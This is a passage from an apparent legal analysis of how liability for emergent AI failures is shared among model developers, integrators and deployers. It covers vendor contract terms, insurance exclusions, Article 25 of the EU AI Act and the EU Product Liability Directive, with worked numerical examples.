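Even if a developer keeps its distance from a customer's product, it is still liable for a defect in its own model. It could also face a claim for aiding and abetting if it keeps providing substantial, tailored help to a customer that it knows is selling a dangerous product. These risks limit how much a developer gains from keeping its distance. But the knowledge requirement may also give it a reason not to find out what its customers are doing, since carelessness about the facts does not amount to actual knowledge.

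It also seems fair that a company with a say in the design should share responsibility for it. The main difficulty is how broadly courts define participation. If they asked whether the supplier helped choose the specific feature that made the product defective, a developer that improved the age checks would not become liable for human mannerisms it had no part in. Conway's order does not draw this distinction. Until an appeals court does, a cautious developer has to budget for litigating the facts, which can be expensive even if it wins.

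The companies can solve much of the problem between themselves. In the example, the developer's help saves the integrator $86,000 in expected damages, so the integrator could cover the developer's $6,000 and its engineers' time and still save money. It could pay a higher price or promise an indemnity. But an indemnity protects the developer only if the integrator can pay it. A developer dealing with a start-up in Character.AI's condition would want the money in advance, and a start-up that expects to be bankrupt before any judgment has little reason to pay for safety.

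## What AI vendors' contracts promise and exclude

In the last example, the integrator would have promised to cover the developer's losses. Several AI companies already require this kind of promise, called an indemnity, in their standard terms, which most customers accept online.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that build on its models. OpenAI issued a similar services agreement in May 2025 and updated it in January 2026. The update kept the same exceptions to its liability cap, according to *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Cohere, a Canadian model developer, has separate terms for customers who reach its models through a cloud marketplace. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reproduces those terms in *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. AWS also resells some developers' models itself,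 under a customer agreement that AWS (2026) last revised in June.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) | Cohere, through a marketplace | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty (a promise about quality) | None; "as is" | The service will materially match its documentation | None; "as is" | None; "as is" |
| Cap (the most the vendor can owe) | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 6 months' fees or $500, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees for the service involved |
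| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Indirect losses, including lost profits | The same, plus injury, death, property damage and inaccurate information | Indirect losses, lost profits and lost customers |
| Vendor's indemnity to the customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims; for AI output, only from listed Amazon services |
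| Customer's indemnity to the vendor | Claims about its inputs or forbidden uses | Claims about its application, its content or forbidden uses | Claims about its data, its breaches, or the model's use with other software | Claims about its use of the service |
| Customer's duty to check | Evaluate outputs; tell users to verify facts | Evaluate outputs | Integrate the model; evaluate outputs | Configure and use the service properly |
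| Notice of changes | No clause about models | Email if an update materially reduces functionality | No clause about changed behaviour | 12 months before ending a material function |
| Records after an incident | No specific duty | No specific duty | Cohere normally has no access to the customer's data | Customer pays for AWS's time answering subpoenas |

### Why an emergent failure may breach no promise

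OpenAI's warranty is the strongest of the four, but it covers only OpenAI's own service. In the mattress case, the model answered from the text it received, as its developer had promised. The shop could prove that the agent misled a customer and still have no claim for breach of warranty. None of the four vendors promises that its product will work safely with other companies' components.

The caps apply to more than broken promises. Anthropic extends its cap to negligence and strict product liability, as far as the law allows. OpenAI lifts its cap for wilful misconduct and gross negligence (carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake). Cohere excludes liability for the losses listed in its contract, even if it was grossly negligent.

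A customer can recover less than the cap if the contract excludes indirect losses. Lost sales after an incident are clearly excluded. Compensation that the shop pays its own customers is harder to classify, because the shop will call it a direct result of the failure and the developer will call it a consequence of the shop's own dealings.

The indemnities favor the vendors. All four vendors protect customers mainly against claims that a product infringes somebody's intellectual property, and all exclude at least some claims that arise from combining it with other products. Customers must protect vendors against a wider range of claims, and the liability caps do not apply to that obligation. If the shop's customer sued OpenAI over the burn from the electric underblanket, the shop would probably have to cover the claim, because it concerns the shop's application. Anthropic requires less protection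 from its customers, but they must still cover claims related to their inputs, which here included the passage without the foam-mattress warning. Anthropic would lose this protection to the extent that the claim arose from its own breach of the agreement or violation of law.

### Testing, changes and records

Anthropic requires customers to tell their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. The consultancy's instruction to keep the small print out of the mattress shop's answers seems to conflict with that duty, so the shop might have been in breach before anything went wrong.

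OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make the user responsible for an AI agent's actions and for oversight suited to the task. The oversight duty, like that of Uber's operator in Tempe, is clearly stated but hard for people to carry out.

Vendors leave testing to the customer even when they help build the system. AWS makes the customer solely responsible for testing whatever its AI consultants provide or recommend. If the consultants fail to work professionally, the customer's only remedy is to have the work redone or get a refund. Cohere requires customers to evaluate outputs but forbids them from using its products for benchmarking. A customer could reasonably argue that checking a model for its own application is not benchmarking, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

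The notice clauses mostly concern lost functions. Suppose a developer updates its model to give more direct answers, and the model stops adding "check the full policy" to its replies. The developer may consider this an improvement, and no function is lost, but the mattress shop loses its last safeguard. OpenAI emails customers only about updates that materially reduce functionality, and they then have five business days to decide whether to leave. AWS (2022) generally promised 12 months' notice before changing an API in a way that would break customers' software, but the corresponding clause in its June 2026 agreement covers only discontinued functions.

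The contracts address records even less. OpenAI's *Business Terms* required a party seeking an indemnity to preserve and share the relevant inputs and outputs. The 2025 agreement that replaced them requires only "reasonable cooperation". None of the four contracts gives an ordinary customer the right to have an old model version kept for reruns like those Anthropic made after the security incidents.

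### A $5 million loss on a $60,000 contract

Suppose a deployer pays a model developer $60,000 a year, and the contract caps the developer's liability at 12 months' fees. An emergent failure harms the deployer's customers, who recover $5 million from the deployer. The deployer then brings a claim against the developer, and an arbitrator finds that the developer broke a promise about its model and was 30 per cent responsible. The cap reduces what the developer owes from $1.5 million to $60,000.

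The developer pays $60,000, or 4 per cent of its share. The deployer bears the remaining $4.94 million. Each row below changes one term and keeps the others the same.

| Term changed | Developer pays | Deployer bears |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $4.94m |
| Cap of six months' fees | $30,000 | $4.97m |
| Cap of ten times the annual fee | $600,000 | $4.4m |
| Cap of $2 million | $1.5m | $3.5m |
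| No cap for gross negligence, which the arbitrator finds | $1.5m | $3.5m |
| No warranty, and no other duty that the developer broke | $0 | $5m |
| Compensation to customers counts as an excluded loss | $0 | $5m |

Raising the cap above $1.5 million makes no difference here, because the developer never owes more than its share. Removing the warranty costs the deployer only $60,000 while the low cap is in place. A deployer with limited bargaining power should therefore ask for both a higher cap and a better warranty, since either alone is worth little.

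Suppose the injured customers sue both companies, and the court, applying several liability, orders the developer to pay its $1.5 million share directly. The cap does not protect the developer, because the customers never agreed to it. But if the deployer promised to indemnify the developer against claims about the deployer's application, the deployer may have to repay the $1.5 million and the developer's legal costs. The deployer would then bear the whole $5 million again. American courts often require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence, so the developer might not recover everything.

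### The case for a low cap

A developer can reasonably object that $60,000 is the price of access to a model and does not include insurance for every business built on it. The developer cannot see most of those businesses or control how much harm they could do.

The average cost of accepting more liability might still be modest. If each of 10,000 such customers had a 0.1 per cent chance a year of a failure that cost the developer $1.5 million, the expected cost would be $1,500 per customer, or 2.5 per cent of the fee. The developer could charge more to cover this, but the failures may not be independent. If one faulty update caused that loss at 1 per cent of the customers, the developer would owe $150 million at once, a quarter of its annual revenue from all 10,000.

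That argument supports having some cap but does little to support setting it at a year's fees. Fees depend on how much a customer uses the model, which has little to do with the damage a failure can cause. A low cap also gives the developer little financial reason, beyond its reputation and possible claims from third parties, to prevent failures that only it could prevent, such as those caused by an unannounced update. A higher limit per customer, combined with an overall limit on losses from the same update, would address the developer's main concern at a lower cost to its customers.

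### Where the contract stops working

These contracts do not bind injured people who never agreed to them. Some laws also override exclusions that an injured person has accepted, such as the EU's ban on contracting out of product liability. The vendors acknowledge such limits in general terms. AWS added references to them in its indemnity and liability clauses in September 2025.

Large customers can negotiate their contracts. Anthropic accepts changes that both parties sign, and Cohere gives a signed order form priority over its standard terms. A small customer is unlikely to get either. AWS's agreement excludes any different terms that a customer puts in its own order or questionnaire.

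Anthropic and OpenAI send most disputes with customers to private arbitration. An arbitrator appointed under the shop's contract with its model developer generally has no power over the search company, which did not sign that contract. The shop might have to bring two cases about the same failure, and could lose both if each arbitrator blames the absent company.

In a longer chain, the deployer may have no contract for services with the model developer. Anthropic and Cohere sell their own models through AWS's Bedrock platform, so a customer there still has an agreement with the developer. But AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models, DeepSeek's models and Google's Gemma models. The customer pays AWS for these, gets no warranty on them and must follow the developers' published licences. AWS's indemnity for AI output covers only its own listed services, and the only foundation models on Google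 Cloud's equivalent list are Google's own.

A software vendor can add another layer of terms. Hyland's *Additional AI Terms* (2026) apply AWS's terms and the model developers' terms to Hyland's customers. IPsoft, which sells AI software, requires customers to verify all outputs and to follow third parties' terms. The company deploying the software at the end of such a chain can owe duties under a developer's terms but have a claim only against its immediate vendor. If that vendor has a low liability cap or cannot pay, the deployer bears the loss. If the deployer cannot pay either, the injured person bears it.

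### How carmakers and battery suppliers shared recall costs

Carmakers often negotiate with suppliers over who pays for a recall and how engineers from both companies will examine failed parts. General Motors and LG, which supplied the batteries for the Chevrolet Bolt, did this after several of the cars caught fire. In July 2021 GM announced that experts from both companies had traced the fires to two rare manufacturing defects in the same battery cell. That October GM said LG Electronics would reimburse it for recall costs. GM expected to recover $1.9 billion of the $2.0 billion it had charged against its profits.

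Dividing the cost was fairly easy because the two companies had evidence of defects in LG's product. Hyundai's recall of about 82,000 electric vehicles earlier that year was closer to an emergent failure. South Korea's transport ministry pointed to defects in LG's battery cells. LG replied that the cells should not be seen as the direct cause, and that Hyundai had misapplied LG's suggestions for fast charging in the battery management software. Hyundai and LG still shared the cost, and LG paid the larger part.

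Both examples involve a large customer that the supplier wanted to keep, so they show what companies can negotiate more than what a small buyer should expect. Engineers could also take the parts out of a car and examine them, whereas an AI customer that wants a similar investigation has to arrange in advance for someone to keep the evidence.

### What insurers exclude and cover

A deployer can insure against some of the losses that its vendors refuse to bear. General liability insurance typically covers claims for injury, property damage and some other harms, such as defamation. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for claims arising from generative AI. The broadest excludes all the kinds of claim listed above, another excludes only defamation and similar claims, and a third applies to separate product liability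 cover.

These exclusions apply only if the insurer adds them to the policy. Under the broadest one, the mattress shop could have to pay for the underblanket burn itself. An ordinary general liability policy would not cover the $900 refund anyway, because it is a purely financial loss. Professional liability insurance may cover such losses, but the American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much wider AI exclusion for those policies.

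In the $5 million example, a policy that paid up to $2 million would reduce the deployer's loss from $4.94 million to $2.94 million. If an exclusion applied, the loss would remain $4.94 million. An insurer that pays can usually take over the deployer's claim against the developer, but the same $60,000 cap limits what it can recover. Insurers therefore have a reason to read a customer's AI contracts before they set a price. Like developers, they also fear that one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

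Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy through the Lloyd's of London market that can pay when a model performs well below its initial measured level. Such a policy suits a model that deteriorates, but it would not have helped in the mattress case, where the model's accuracy had not fallen. A deployer worried about emergent failures needs the insurer to measure the performance of the whole agent.

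### Clauses for a failure between components

EU law will require written agreements for some high-risk AI systems, but companies elsewhere can adopt useful clauses without waiting for a regulator. They can start by attaching the assumptions of use to the contract. In the mattress case, the developer would state that its model needs the complete text of any policy, and the shop would name who checks that the search tool supplies it. The parties could then prove a breach.

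Notice should cover changes in behaviour as well as lost functions. The developer could give 30 days' warning before replacing a model version and keep the old one available during that time, so the shop can run its own test questions on both. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, with notice as soon as possible afterwards.

After an incident, each company should preserve its logs, instructions and settings, and the developer should keep the model version involved. The search tool's records matter as much as the model's, since they show what the tool did not retrieve. Privacy law may limit how long the companies can keep customers' messages, so they could store only the conversations connected with the incident. The companies should then investigate together, with an independent expert who can see confidential material from each of them. The shop's contracts with both suppliers have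 to include the same clause requiring this, or one supplier can refuse to take part.

Some investigations will fail, as the one into Flight 72's air data unit did. The companies can agree in advance on a default division of the loss for those cases. Suppose the deployer will bear 60 per cent of an unexplained loss, the model developer 25 per cent and the search company 15 per cent, with the developer's payment capped at $1 million. If the loss is $5 million, the search company pays $750,000 and the developer pays $1 million, because its $1.25 million share exceeds the cap. The deployer bears the remaining $3.25 million, instead of the $4.94 million it bore under the original contract.

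A default can also tempt a company to obstruct the investigation. If the developer's engineers suspect that their model caused most of the harm, a fixed 25 per cent share gives the developer a reason to leave the failure unexplained. The contract could remove that advantage by making any company that loses or withholds its records bear a larger share, with no cap.

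## The information duties in Article 25 of the EU AI Act

Small companies usually cannot make a large supplier accept clauses like these. Article 25 of the EU's AI Act should help some of them from December 2027. It will require the provider of a "high-risk" AI system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and help the suppliers must give. The EU amended the article in July 2026, days before it was first due to apply.

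### Which companies and systems it covers

The Act places most duties for an AI system on its provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. When a product combines several companies' components, the provider is usually the integrator. The deployer also has duties. The developer of a "general-purpose AI model" is a provider under the Act too, but with separate duties, including documenting the model for companies that build on it. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, notes that the system depends heavily on how complete this documentation is.

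A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do, or because it serves one of the sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as recruitment. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of a tool that matches and ranks job applicants. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never listed systems that profile people. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, involving a person in the decision does not by itself change the classification.

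Most of this report's earlier examples therefore fall outside Article 25. The mattress shop's agent answers questions about refunds, which is not a listed purpose. Cars and aircraft are mostly exempt from the Act because the EU is putting AI requirements into those industries' own rules. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act to move machinery into the same group.

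### How another company becomes the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25*, an online copy of the amended text, lists three ways in which a deployer, distributor or other company takes over the provider's duties:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk. This includes general-purpose systems.

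The original company, which the Act calls the initial provider, then stops being the provider of that system. The article allows the companies to divide the duties differently by contract in the case of rebranding, but does not mention this option for the other two cases.

The second case is the hardest to apply because AI systems change often and companies need to know which changes count as substantial. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still writing guidelines on this question and on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation.

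A separate rule covers manufacturers of products such as medical devices. If an AI system is a safety component of the product and carries the manufacturer's name, the manufacturer is the provider, whether the system comes with the product or enters service later. A company that sells a scanner with another firm's diagnostic software under its own brand is therefore responsible for the software too, much as Boeing answered to the regulator for a battery it had not designed.

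### What the initial provider must hand over

The initial provider must cooperate closely with the new provider. Since the amendment, this includes providing, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. The article previously required the "necessary information" and the reasonably expected technical access and other assistance, wording that was more open to dispute.

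The duty to disclose known limitations would help with a problem like Mobileye's, since Mobileye knew that its braking system would not respond to crossing vehicles. It would not help with the gap in Airbus's filter, because nobody had found it. Access for testing is more useful in that case, because it lets the new provider look for weaknesses that the initial provider missed.

The initial provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in its terms of use may be enough. A vendor that wants customers in recruitment or medicine has a commercial reason to leave that sentence out, but others have little to lose by including it. A customer that ignores the ban still becomes the provider and takes on all of a provider's duties, but it has no right to the information from the initial provider.

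The opt-out is also badly drafted. It disables the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the initial provider from its role. On a literal reading, a vendor that forbids high-risk use would remain the provider if a customer disobeyed. Lawmakers probably did not intend this, since the opt-out goes on to mention only cooperation and documentation.

### The written agreement with suppliers

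The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with each third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs, given the generally acknowledged state of the art, to comply fully with the Act. It covers less than a development interface agreement in the car industry, which also divides the safety work between the parties.

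Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are publishing a general-purpose model. The developer of an openly licensed model therefore seems to need an agreement with companies that may have downloaded the model without telling the developer. The AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms for these agreements, free of charge.

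### What the amendment changed about models and fines

In April 2026, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials wanted to extend the cooperation duties to developers of general-purpose models and make breaches punishable. The final text names AI models among the things suppliers provide. This may only make explicit what the earlier text covered, since Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, had already interpreted "components" in that text to include models.

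A bigger change is that authorities will be able to fine companies for breaching either the duty to hand over information or the duty to make a written agreement. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a model developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. The amendment extends this to "small mid-caps", the next size up, so one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €3 million.

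Authorities may not be able to fine every supplier. The new provision covers the obligations of "providers and operators". Model developers count as providers under the definition in Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties*. The Act's definition of an operator includes providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers and distributors, but a company that only sells data or runs an ordinary web service seems to be none of these. If a data seller refuses to sign an agreement, an authority might be able to fine the high-risk system's provider but not the seller.

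The duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, 16 months later than first planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the applicable date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An AI product built on a hosted model may not stay exempt for long, because the developer may update the model. The amendment that delayed the duties does not settle whether such an update counts as a change in the product's design.

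### A screening tool made from four suppliers' parts

Suppose a recruitment agency licenses a general-purpose assistant that drafts emails and summarises documents. The assistant's vendor built it on another company's model, which runs on that company's servers. The agency adds a dataset of career histories bought from a data company and instructs the assistant to score job applicants out of 100. The assistant also calls a web service that looks up professional registrations. A hospital licenses the finished tool and interviews only applicants who score at least 70.

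The agency becomes the provider because it has given the assistant a new, high-risk purpose. It could not rely on the exemption for minor tasks. The European Commission rejects that exemption for a similar tool because the tool's recommendations directly affect which candidates reach employers.

| Who owes it | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant vendor | Agency | Documentation, known limitations and access for testing, unless it forbade high-risk use; a written agreement |
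| Model developer | Assistant vendor | Documentation of the model, under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models |
| Model developer | Agency | A written agreement, if the article applies to suppliers with no direct contract |
| Data company | Agency | A written agreement, probably covering the data's contents, quality and gaps |
| Web service | Agency | A written agreement, if the article applies to services called while the tool is running |
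| Agency | Hospital | A system that meets the high-risk requirements, with instructions for use |
| Hospital | Applicants and the authorities | Human oversight, monitoring, use according to the instructions, and logs kept for at least six months |

Suppose a nurse applies after two years of parental leave. Without the leave, she would have scored 82. The data company had removed incomplete careers from its dataset, so the tool treats her break as unusual and deducts 8 points. Her registration has lapsed and she is renewing it, but the web service lists only current registrations, so she loses another 8. Either deduction alone would have left her with 74 and an interview, but the two together leave her with 66, which is too low for one.

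If each product matched its description, this is an emergent failure in the strict sense. The agency is responsible for finding it because no other company can see both deductions, but it needs to know what to look for. If the data company disclosed that it had removed incomplete careers, and the web service explained what a missing entry means, the agency could test the tool on applicants returning from leave. Article 25 lets the agency demand the data company's disclosure. Whether the agency can also demand the web service's explanation depends on the article's scope.

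### Suppliers with no direct contract

Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, argues in his paper for CERRE that companies see too little of their own supply chains to make every agreement Article 25 seems to require. In the example, the agency has a contract with the assistant's vendor but none with the model developer.

Article 25 mentions only agreements between the provider and each supplier, which suggests that the agency must reach one with the model developer too. The number of agreements could become unmanageable. If 50 agencies used the same assistant, and it combined models from four developers, each agency would need five agreements, one with the vendor and one with each developer, for a total of 250. If the vendor collected the developers' information and passed it on, it would need only 54 agreements, one with each agency and one with each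 developer.

Schnurr recommends passing information along the supply chain. He would limit the article's duties to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. In support, he cites a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, that refers to components "incorporated by the provider into the AI system". Each direct supplier would then need contracts requiring its own suppliers to give it the information it must pass on to the provider.

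The practical argument for limiting Article 25 to direct contracts is strong, because a company cannot sign an agreement with a supplier it cannot identify. But that limit would let a model developer avoid Article 25 by selling only through a reseller. AWS already resells some developers' models without a warranty, and a reseller may know little about how the developer trained or tested them. The developer would still have to provide the standard documentation for general-purpose models, but Schnurr says that high-risk uses may require more. His proposal therefore works only if someone makes the upstream companies cooperate. He acknowledges that Article 25 largely leaves this unaddressed and asks for official guidance.

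Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the research series, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the paper's contents. Their involvement is relevant because limiting the duties to direct contracts would spare large technology suppliers some work. But the proposal would also require work from some of them, since a cloud company such as Microsoft often has the direct contract and would have to gather information from upstream developers.

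### Services chosen while the tool is running

An agreement is harder to arrange for the web service than for the model. An AI agent may not choose a service until it needs one, and the company that runs the service may never learn what the agent is doing. Many of these services are free to use, but few have the open-source licence that would exempt them.

Under Schnurr's rule, the service would owe the agency nothing because they have no contract about the screening tool. He also wants suppliers to be able to prohibit high-risk use in their terms, as initial providers can. This prohibition would not protect a supplier with a direct contract if it had marketed its product for high-risk uses, or had known of the use and accepted it. This test is better than relying on the terms alone, because it prevents a supplier from forbidding a use in the small print while profiting from it.

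That leaves the agency with a component it knows little about. The agency could restrict the assistant to a short list of services whose operators have signed agreements. This would make the assistant less flexible, but the agency could then find out what a missing registration means before the tool deducts points for it.

### Several models and their combined behaviour

The assistant might consist of several agents, each running on a different company's model. One could summarise the application, another check its claims and a third give the score. Schnurr points out that documentation of each model is then not enough, because the models may behave in new ways when they interact.

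The assistant's vendor can best explain how the agents work together, but it had no reason to analyse hiring risks while it was selling a general assistant. The agency knows the purpose but may not know how many models are involved. Schnurr leaves open how much the vendor must contribute. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines apply the high-risk rules even when the work is split among connected agents, if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

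Schnurr suggests that what a provider may ask of a supplier should depend partly on how strongly the component affects the system's risks. Each request should also relate to a specific duty under the Act, so that suppliers do not have to answer endless speculative questions. The risk criterion works well for the dataset, because the agency can measure its effect on the scores by removing it. The criterion is circular for interacting models, because the agency may need the supplier's information before it can tell how much a model matters.

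### Trade secrets and investigations

Suppliers may refuse to share test results, training data or security weaknesses because competitors or attackers could use them. The Act protects trade secrets but does not define how far that protection limits the duty to inform. Schnurr proposes matching the method of disclosure to the sensitivity of the information. A supplier would publish general facts, share more sensitive ones with the provider under a confidentiality agreement, and submit the most sensitive facts to a regulator or a trusted outside body for checking.

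The last option resembles METR's access to Anthropic's records and has a similar weakness. The agency would learn that somebody had checked the model, but perhaps not which applicants it scores badly. Article 25 also requires suppliers to inform the provider, rather than a regulator. Schnurr thinks companies could arrange for an outside checker by contract, but that sending information to regulators instead would need official guidance.

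He also distinguishes information that suppliers should send unprompted from information they should give on request. The model developer should announce an update, because the agency cannot ask about a change it has not heard of. The agency should ask when it notices an odd pattern of scores, and should also report the pattern back, since other companies may be using the same component.

The Act does little to secure suppliers' cooperation after something has gone wrong, when it matters most. The provider of a high-risk system must report and investigate serious incidents, but the Act creates no separate duty for suppliers to help. The agency's rights depend on its written agreements. It must keep the logs it controls, but the model's logs are on the developer's servers. Schnurr concedes that voluntary cooperation may fail when a serious incident occurs, and suggests that the companies agree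 in advance on what happens if a supplier cannot or will not provide information. He also wants the authorities to consider mechanisms beyond contracts.

### What the rejected applicant can claim

Article 25 makes one provider responsible for the whole system's compliance and requires other companies to give it information, but it does not provide compensation for harm. The nurse can complain to the authority that enforces the Act, and she may have a right to an explanation of the decision. EdLaw's *Remedies and penalties* sets out both remedies. Neither would get her the interview or any money, and a fine on the agency wouldn't either. To claim damages, she would have to use another law, such as one against discrimination.

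If the data company had agreed in writing to disclose gaps in its dataset and concealed one, the agency could sue for breach of contract and might recover something. But Article 25 does not override a supplier's liability cap, so the agency may still have to bear most of the loss.

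## Joint liability under the EU Product Liability Directive

The AI Act gives an injured person no claim for damages, so people hurt by AI products in the EU will mostly turn to product liability law. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, even if they were careful. Under Article 12, companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect the whole sum from any of them. This helps the victim only if more than one company is liable, and after an emergent failure in the strict sense there may be only one.

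### Which products and countries it covers

The Directive covers products that reach the EU market or go into service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. The original text started a day later, so neither directive would have covered a product first sold on 9 December. The EU corrected this in May 2026. Substantial modification can probably bring an older product under the new rules, because the recitals treat the modified product as new, even when the change comes from a software update or an AI system's continued learning.

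Directives work through national laws. All 27 member states must have theirs in force by 9 December, but many will be late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (Reed Smith, 2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October and that it applies from 9 December. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that Austria's government had not yet sent parliament a bill on 4 December. A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, so victims in late countries may have to rely on older national law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

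### What an injured person has to prove

A successful claim has four steps:

1. A product caused the harm. Article 4 counts software as a product, and the recitals include AI systems and software that people use over the internet.
2. The claimant suffered a kind of damage listed in Article 6: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or loss of data.
3. The product was defective. Under Article 7, this means that it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.
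4. The defect caused the damage.

The claimant has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the liable company. This helps her when a supplier is hard to identify. Her right normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

In Florida, Megan Garcia had to argue that a chatbot app was a product. Under the Directive the app is a product, but what it writes may not be, because the recitals exclude information. The mattress shop could therefore argue that its agent's advice about the underblanket is not a product. The recitals give media files and e-books as examples of excluded content, which suggests that lawmakers were thinking of published works and not of software that composes answers, but courts have not yet decided.

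### Defective products made of sound parts

Article 7 concerns the safety of the product as a whole, so a manufacturer cannot defeat a claim by showing that every part met its specification. In the lane-keeping example, a court could find the car defective because the steering assistance stopped too late, without finding a defect in any part. Article 11 supports this reading because it gives component makers a defence when the defect comes from the finished product's design.

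When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider all the circumstances, including the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. The maker of a home robot therefore has to allow for the customer's smart doors and speakers, even though it sold neither. Courts must also consider a product's ability to learn after sale. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so an owner's manual like Tesla's would not be a complete defence.

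Not every AI error is a defect. If a skin-cancer detector is advertised as 94 per cent accurate, people are not entitled to expect it to be right every time, so one wrong diagnosis would be weak evidence of a defect. The claimant would have to show that the detector made more mistakes than people are entitled to expect, or a kind of mistake that a safe product would avoid. A defect is easier to prove in a machine that runs into someone than in one that gives advice.

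### Which companies are liable

| Company | When it is liable | Its main way out |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer of the finished product | The product is defective, whether or not a component is | The general defences in Article 11, such as a defect that nobody could have discovered |
| Maker of a component | The component is defective, the manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration, and it made the product defective | The defect comes from the product's design or the manufacturer's instructions |
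| Company that substantially modifies a product and supplies it or puts it into service | As if it were the manufacturer | The defect lies in a part that the modification did not affect |
| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU | The general defences |
| Distributor | It cannot name a liable company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request | Naming one |

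The component maker's position is the least certain. A component that works well alone can still be defective, because software is itself a product and Article 7's test for defectiveness applies to it. A company that sells a model for use in robots can expect customers to connect it to sensors. If the model becomes dangerous with a common type of sensor, a court might find it defective even though it works well with other types.

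The component maker can then try to prove that the robot's design or the robot maker's instructions caused the defect. Under American law, a supplier of a sound component can be liable if it substantially participates in integrating that component, but the Directive has no such rule. A model developer can therefore help a European customer test its own product with less fear of strict liability, though the developer could still be liable under national law if it does that work carelessly.

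A component counts only if the manufacturer integrated it or consented to its integration. According to the recitals, making a connection technically possible is not enough to show consent. The builder of an AI agent that finds its own web services might argue that it only made the connection possible. This argument seems weak, because the builder's own product chose the service. The Directive exempts developers who supply free software outside any commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into its product is liable for any defect.

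A manufacturer can normally escape liability for a defect that arose after the product reached the market, but not when the defect comes from software or updates within its control, or from a lack of updates needed for safety. It can also argue that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is judged by the most advanced knowledge accessible, whether or not the company had it. The defence would rarely succeed for emergent failures, because the parts usually behave in ways that somebody has documented, and testing them together would have revealed the conflict. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence.

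### Evidence held by several companies

A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Article 9 limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and lets courts protect trade secrets. The defendant may have to compile the evidence in a form an outsider can understand. If it fails to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective.

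The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

The most important presumption for AI is in Article 10(4). It applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume the defect, the link or both, and the defendant may rebut the presumption. A claimant in an AI case does not have to explain how the system works or why that makes proof hard. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make the presumption easier to obtain, although Article 3 generally forbids national rules stricter or more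 lenient than the Directive.

These rules work less well when the evidence is spread among several companies. Article 9 covers only evidence the defendant has, and leaves evidence held by others to national law. A victim who sues only the robot maker might never see the model developer's logs, so she has a reason to sue every supplier at the start. It is also doubtful whether a court could order reruns like those Anthropic made after the security incidents, because the recitals refer to compiling evidence that already exists, and a rerun produces new evidence.

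### A robot that stops noticing feet

Suppose a Dutch company sells a home robot that carries laundry. A model developer supplies the robot's movement-planning software, which it runs on its own servers. A small firm supplies the distance sensor and its driver, the software that passes on the readings. The sensor cannot measure distances under 20 centimetres, so the driver sends a zero when an object is closer than that. The planning software treats a zero as an obstacle and stops the robot.

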